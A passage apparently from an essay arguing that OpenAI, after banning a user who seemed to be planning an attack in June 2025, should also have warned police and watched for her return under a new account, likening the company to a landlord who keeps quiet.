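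OpenAI had at least as much responsibility to act in June 2025 as the landlord did, because it had trained investigators and a procedure for contacting the police. Closing the account was a reasonable way to stop ChatGPT from helping her, but it did nothing to protect the people she might attack. It was as if the landlord had evicted the tenant and told nobody what he had read. The company also lost its best source of information about her plans, and when she came back under another account, its staff did not recognise it. Watching for her return would have been a search for one particular person rather than an open-ended search for danger, and OpenAI knew how easily she could start using the same product again.
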